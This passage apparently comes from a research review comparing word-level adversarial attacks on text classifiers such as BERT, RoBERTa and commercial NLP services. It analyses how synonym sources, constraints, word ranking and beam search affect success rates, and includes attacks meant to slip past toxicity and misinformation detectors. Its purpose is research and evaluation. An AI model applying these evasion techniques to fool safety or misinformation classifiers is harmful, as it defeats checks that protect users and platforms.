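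| Synonym source | Limit on each word | Limit on the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Embedding similarity | BERTScore |
| HowNet | None | BERTScore |
| WordNet | None | Universal Sentence Encoder similarity |

BERTScore compares two texts by matching their tokens' BERT embeddings. All the similarity thresholds were 0.9, and every replacement had to keep the original word's part of speech. Yoo and colleagues left out the word-similarity test for HowNet and WordNet, partly because they assumed that human-made databases would supply suitable synonyms. Part of HowNet's lead over the embedding synonyms may therefore come from the missing test.

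TFAdjusted is a cleaner test of constraints, because Morris and colleagues changed TextFooler's constraints but kept its search the same. The attack's success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. Yoo and colleagues used automatic measures to assess the quality of their altered texts, so their results do not show how many of the successful attacks using HowNet a reader would accept.

The target model also affected the success rate. With embedding synonyms and unknown-token ranking, the attack succeeded on 49.3% of Yelp reviews against the LSTM and 33.2% against BERT.

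Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, also found that elaborate searches had little advantage. On TextAttack's benchmark tasks, they tested an optimisation method that estimates gradients from queries. It brought no improvement under the usual constraints and only a slight one without them. Simple nearest-neighbour rules, which chose edits without querying the target, succeeded on many texts with about a tenth as many queries. Without constraints, these rules succeeded on almost all texts.

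Berger and colleagues conclude that the benchmark tasks are too easy and the constraints too strict for meaningful research on black-box attacks. Morris and colleagues had found TextFooler's constraints too loose. Both can be right, because a filter can accept bad replacements and still reject good ones.

### When the order of the words matters

With embedding synonyms, unknown-token ranking beat random order by only 3.3 points on Yelp, whereas in DeepWordBug's experiment random selection did far worse than selection by queries. One likely reason for the difference is that DeepWordBug had a fixed budget of 30 edits, while the attacks in this benchmark could keep replacing words as long as the constraints allowed.

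Order mattered much more with HowNet synonyms. The attack succeeded on 72.3% of the Yelp reviews with random order, 77.6% with gradient ranking and 92.3% with unknown-token ranking. The BERTScore limit may explain this, since it applies to the whole text. If the attack first replaces words that hardly affect the prediction, it has less of the permitted change left for the words that matter. The same limit applied to the embedding synonyms, but the extra word-similarity test may have ruled out so many replacements that order made little difference.

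Gradient ranking was less reliable than these Yelp results suggest. On SNLI with HowNet synonyms, it succeeded on 68.4% of the pairs, compared with 82.6% for random order. Like DeepWordBug's gradient baseline, it ranks words only by the size of the gradient and ignores which replacements are available.

Considering the available synonyms when ranking words can help considerably. In attacks on BERT using film-review sentences and HowNet synonyms, unknown-token ranking succeeded on 53.6% of sentences, while PWWS, which considers the synonyms, succeeded on 73.6%. But PWWS needed 205 queries, almost as many as greedy search, which succeeded on 78.6% with 214.

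### TextBugger with and without gradients

*TextBugger* describes two versions of the same attack, one for white-box access and one for score access. Both versions try five edits on each selected word:

- inserting a space
- deleting a letter
- swapping two neighbouring letters
- replacing a character with a similar-looking one or a neighbour on the keyboard
- replacing the whole word with one of its five nearest neighbours in an embedding space

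Both versions of the attack keep the edit that most lowers the score of the correct class, and stop when the prediction changes or the text becomes too dissimilar to the original. They differ in how they find important words. The white-box version ranks all the words by gradient. The version with score access first queries the model with each sentence separately, discards any whose label differs from that of the whole text, and starts with the sentence that has the highest score. It then ranks the words in that sentence by deleting each one.

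The researchers ran the white-box version on three models they had trained themselves. They ran the score-based version mainly on online services, including those of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM. The table shows the range of success rates across the targets.

| Texts | White-box version | Score-based version |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 86.7% to 95.2% | 65.7% to 100% |
| Film-review sentences | 80.2% to 92.7% | 65.5% to 98.8% |
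| Toxic comments | 82.5% to 94.8% | 58.2% to 82.1% |

The score-based version did better on some targets and worse on others, but the two versions attacked different models, so these results can't isolate the effect of access. Even on the same model, the versions would differ in the sentence-ranking step as well as in access.

The white-box version also uses scores to choose the edit, so the gradient affects only the order in which it edits the words. The benchmark by Yoo and colleagues tests this use of gradients better, because it compares the rankings on the same model with the same edits.

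The researchers also compared the score-based version of TextBugger with DeepWordBug on the same services. On Amazon's service, TextBugger succeeded on 100% of IMDB reviews and DeepWordBug on 68.1%. The two attacks had the same target but differed in several ways, including the kinds of edit they make and how they choose among them.

### BeamAttack: wider searches and another way to rank words

In June 2025, Fazla and colleagues published an extended version of BeamAttack, which combines beam search with replacement words from RoBERTa. It can also delete a word or leave it unchanged. Once the search finds a set number of successful texts, the attack returns the one that scores closest in meaning to the original on an automatic measure.

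They tested the attack on five tasks related to misinformation, such as recognising rumours and propaganda. The targets were a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), BERT, and a version of RoBERTa trained to resist attacks. The attack succeeded on 80% to 100% of the texts, depending on the task and target.

In some smaller tests, Fazla and colleagues changed only how the attack ranks words. The usual method is BERT-Attack's, which masks each word in turn. The alternative, LIME, queries the target model with many altered versions of the text and fits a simple model to estimate each word's contribution. The table compares the two methods by BODEGA score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines success with similarity in meaning and spelling.

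| Task and target | Score, masking | Score, LIME | Queries, masking | Queries, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking, BiLSTM | 0.764 | 0.751 | 1,549 | 2,597 |
| News bias, BiLSTM | 0.903 | 0.891 | 666 | 1,529 |
| Rumours, BERT | 0.687 | 0.538 | 5,947 | 16,343 |
| Fact-checking, BERT | 0.779 | 0.804 | 733 | 5,520 |
| Fact-checking, RoBERTa | 0.811 | 0.811 | 112 | 557 |
| COVID-19, RoBERTa, wide beam | 0.585 | 0.486 | 5,505 | 9,714 |
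| COVID-19, RoBERTa, narrow beam | 0.532 | 0.550 | 973 | 1,858 |

LIME always needed more queries, and it clearly improved the score in only two of the seven tests. Many of its queries come from the roughly 500 altered versions it uses per text. Masking each word takes only about 47 queries for fact-checking texts, which average 47 words.

On the COVID-19 texts, masking did better than LIME with a wide beam but worse with a narrow one. If this reversal is real, the best ranking method depends on the search it is used with, and results from one beam width may not apply to another. But the wide-beam result for masking matches one the paper reports elsewhere for a sample of only ten texts, so the reversal could be due to chance.

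In another test, Fazla and colleagues increased the beam width from 10 to 100 on 30 propaganda texts, with RoBERTa as the target. The score rose from 0.44 to 0.55, and the average number of queries rose from 531 to 16,500. However, they increased the number of replacements tried per word at the same time.

A separate test fixed the beam width at 40 to help distinguish the two effects. Trying 70 replacements per word instead of 40 raised the score from 0.51 to 0.53. Increasing the beam width to 70 as well gave the same score after rounding. In this range, trying more replacements may therefore explain most of the gain, although 30 texts are too few to be sure.

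In a 2024 competition, human judges rated a sample of BeamAttack's texts, almost all of them fact-checking texts altered to fool RoBERTa. They judged that only 7% kept their original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. One altered text says that the band Rage Against the Machine "stopped being pants" instead of "stopped being together". Yet BeamAttack's fact-checking texts against RoBERTa averaged 0.84 out of 1 on the automatic measure of meaning. A wider search can find texts with higher automatic scores, but those scores may not match readers' judgments.

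### Choices that these experiments do not separate

None of these experiments compares distance measures while holding constant how much people think the text has changed. To do that, researchers would first need readers to rate texts altered under different limits, such as a maximum number of character edits, a maximum number of changed words or a minimum sentence similarity. They could then set each limit so that the altered texts received the same average rating, and run the same search against the same model under each limit.

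Existing studies with readers compare whole attacks. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that readers gave the correct label to more than 80% of the altered texts for four of the nine attacks they tested, but the attacks differed in their edits, constraints and searches. In the TextBugger study, readers labelled 95.5% of the original texts and 94.9% of the altered ones correctly. These figures combine the white-box and score-based versions, so they don't show whether access affected readability.

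The ratings would also have to cover texts that fooled the model, because these may differ from the rest. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, readers judged that 90% of the unsuccessful hand-made alterations kept the original sentiment, but only 58% of the successful ones did. Two attacks with the same limits could therefore make equally noticeable changes on average but differ in how many of their successes are real adversarial examples.

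The effect of searching among vectors instead of texts is also hard to isolate. The comparisons of TextHoaxer and LeapAttack with the label-only genetic attack come close to doing so, but those attacks also differ in their objectives and in how they use each query. A cleaner test would give a vector search and a text search the same objective, replacement words and number of queries.

Yoo and colleagues also did not separate the source of synonyms from the constraints. They could have done so by applying the same whole-text similarity test to all three sources and dropping the extra test for embedding synonyms. This experiment would be fairly easy to run in TextAttack because its components are separate.
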